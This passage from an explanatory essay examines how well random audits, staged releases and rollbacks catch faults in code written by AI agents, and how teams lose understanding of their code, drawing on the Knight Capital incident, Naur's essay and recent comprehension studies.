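$$1 - \frac{180}{200} \times \frac{179}{199} \times \frac{178}{198} \times \frac{177}{197} \times \frac{176}{196} \approx 0.41$$

Each fraction is the chance that one of the faulty changes falls outside the sample, given that the ones before it did. The auditor would have to read 74 of the 200 changes to raise the 41 percent to 90 percent.

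The auditor must also recognise the fault. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked programmers to look for planted faults in short pieces of code that they had never seen before. They found 66.9 percent. With that recognition rate, the chance of finding at least one fault falls to

$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.669)^5 \approx 0.29$$

This is probably generous, because the participants knew the code contained faults and an auditor wouldn't know this. On average, the audit would find one third of a fault and leave more than four and a half in the code.

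Audits are more useful for estimating the number of faults than for removing them, though a sample of 20 is too small to estimate much. Even if 26 of the 200 changes were faulty, about one sample in twenty would contain none of them. A team learns more by combining the results of many audits. It can also use the results to check its risk scores, because a random sample includes changes with low scores, and faults in those changes show where the scoring is wrong. If somebody deliberately spread harm over several innocent-looking changes, random selection would at least make it hard to predict which changes an auditor will read.

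Faults in combinations almost always escape an audit of this kind. The chance that all three voucher changes fall into the same sample of 20 is

$$\frac{20}{200} \times \frac{19}{199} \times \frac{18}{198} \approx 0.0009$$

or less than one in a thousand. An auditor who wants to find such faults should draw files or rules at random instead of pull requests, and read everything that has happened to each since the last audit. Drawing "vouchers" from a list of 20 rules has a chance of one in twenty.

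### Staged release

In a staged release, the new version first reaches a few users, and the team extends it to everyone only if nothing goes wrong. This check can catch faults that no reviewer imagined, because it runs the combined code on real cases, but it needs enough of them. Suppose the shop gets 100,000 orders a day, gives the new version 1 percent of them, and has a fault that affects one order in 10,000. The chance of seeing even one bad order is

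$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.10$$

on the first day and about 50 percent after a week. Rare faults therefore need a long trial. Anthropic promised trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make Claude Code less capable, after three changes had done so in March and April 2026.

Those changes also show why it helps to release one thing at a time. Each reached a different share of users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback. If agents release 14 changes a day, some overlap is unavoidable, and the team at least needs a record of which changes each user had.

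Knight had also installed its new code in stages, a few servers at a time from 27 July. This didn't help, because the trading programme that used the code began only on 1 August. A staged rollout tests only the code that runs during the rollout.

A person or program must also notice when a result is wrong. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The regulator found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Such a comparison would have detected the fault whichever changes had caused it. The shop's equivalent is a count of paid orders per voucher, because each fraudulent reuse otherwise looks like an ordinary sale.

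### Undoing an early change

Rollback limits the damage when a release goes wrong, and it works best immediately. Suppose that each new change builds on one earlier change, chosen at random. Let $S_m$ be the number of changes in the group formed by change $k$ and everything built on it, directly or indirectly, once the codebase has $m$ changes. The next change joins the group with probability $S_m / m$, so the group's expected size grows by a factor of $(m+1)/m$ with each change. It starts at 1, and after $n$ changes it is

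$$E[S_n] = \frac{k+1}{k} \times \frac{k+2}{k+1} \times \dots \times \frac{n}{n-1} = \frac{n}{k}$$

If the team finds a fault in change 10 right after change 20, it has to reconsider two changes on average, including the faulty one. If it finds the fault after change 200, it has to reconsider 20. A fault in change 100 found at that point would require reconsidering only two on average, because later changes have had less time to collect dependents. These averages assume that each new change builds on an earlier one chosen at random. In real code, a function that the whole program uses will collect dependents much faster.

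Suppose another agent adds gift cards to the shop in September. Customers can use a gift card repeatedly until the balance is gone, and the code treats it as a kind of voucher. If somebody reverts the May change in October, the payment step will reject every gift card on its second use. The right repair is a new check that distinguishes gift cards from vouchers.

Rollback can even make things worse. Knight's staff responded to the runaway orders by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This restored the old version, and Power Peg started on those servers too.

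Teams often put a new feature behind a flag so they can switch it off without changing the code. This keeps an early change easy to undo as long as both versions still work, so teams need to test both. They also need to remove old flags, as Knight Capital's reuse of one showed.

### What people still have to understand

All of these checks need a person who knows what the software is supposed to do, because somebody has to write the list of rules, decide whether a failing test is obsolete and recognise a faulty result. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in a 1985 essay, *Programming as Theory Building*, that this knowledge is the main product of programming. He called it the program's theory, and it includes how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to change it to meet a new demand. He thought code and documents could never fully record this knowledge.

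Naur's example was a compiler that a second team set out to extend. The team had the complete code, full documentation and advice from the original authors, but it still tended to propose patches that worked around the compiler's structure. The original authors could see at once how to make the same changes simply within that structure. Years later, after other programmers had extended the compiler without that advice, the structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up.

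Recent writers call a similar loss *cognitive debt*, which *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) defines as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. Teams have always had some of it, but a programmer who writes even messy code has to form a partial picture of how it works, and somebody who accepts an agent's code doesn't have to. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) warns that a developer may integrate working code without knowing "which business rules must always hold", and the July reviewer of the voucher change lacked that knowledge.

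Oertel and colleagues measured part of this loss. Their 35 participants, from students to professional developers, wrote one short Java method alone, wrote another with a chat model, and only read the description of a third method. The experimenter then planted faults in all three methods and unexpectedly asked the participants to find them.

| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with the model | Hadn't seen it |
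|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked lines that weren't faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Using the model saved ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching. The added time might be larger in other settings, because the methods were short, the participants had written them within the same session, and a chat model leaves more for the programmer to do than an agent. A team whose agents merge their own changes is closer to the last column. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

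Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 54 students built websites. Those who used a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. In another study, with 15 participants, GitHub Copilot improved performance but not understanding, although people who checked their work often understood more. Both studies are small, and neither followed participants for months, over which forgetting would add to the loss of understanding.

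Review used to fill some of the gaps in developers' knowledge of the codebase, because reviewers learn about code their colleagues wrote. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that automated review loses this benefit. They consider the tradeoff worthwhile for now because RADAR handles mostly routine changes, but say this may change as it covers more.

### Can agents explain the code when somebody asks?

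Naur's second team had only documents and a few advisers, but a developer today can ask an agent why the payment step doesn't check vouchers and get an answer within a minute. On this view, nobody needs to keep the theory in their head, because an agent can rebuild the relevant part when needed. This is partly right, since an agent's answer about what the code does now is often better than a colleague's memory.

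Questions about what the code should do are harder. The agent might truthfully answer that somebody removed the lookup in May because the checkout page already had one. But it can't tell from the code whether the owner wants vouchers to work twice on repeat orders, unless somebody wrote the rule down. If the written rule is out of date, the agent may repeat it confidently. Amazon says that in the one outage that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

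Some teams already rely on agents to understand the code for them. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer who said, when discussing how to find bugs, that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The team then runs its regression tests to check the agent's repair. The practice got an effectiveness rating of 53.9 percent, and the study concludes that it bypasses the lack of understanding and increases dependence on AI. It can work for years if the tests are good. It fails when the agent can't find the fault, or when its repair passes the tests but breaks an untested rule.

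Agents also tend to explain a failure from the code and the logs, which may not show what the program did. Law writes in *Why coding agents aren’t delivering the promised gains for engineering* that 93 percent of engineering organisations have had an AI hallucination lead to a wrong diagnosis. He gives no source for the figure, which counts any organisation that has had even one such diagnosis, and his company, Undo, sells tools for root-cause analysis. Still, his advice to give agents a record of what happened when the code ran is sound, because a person can then check the agent's explanation against that record.

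That suggests asking for explanations that somebody can test. The shop's owner can ask the agent to send a used voucher through every route to payment and show the results, instead of asking whether used vouchers are safe. She can do this without reading any code, but she has to remember that a voucher should work only once.
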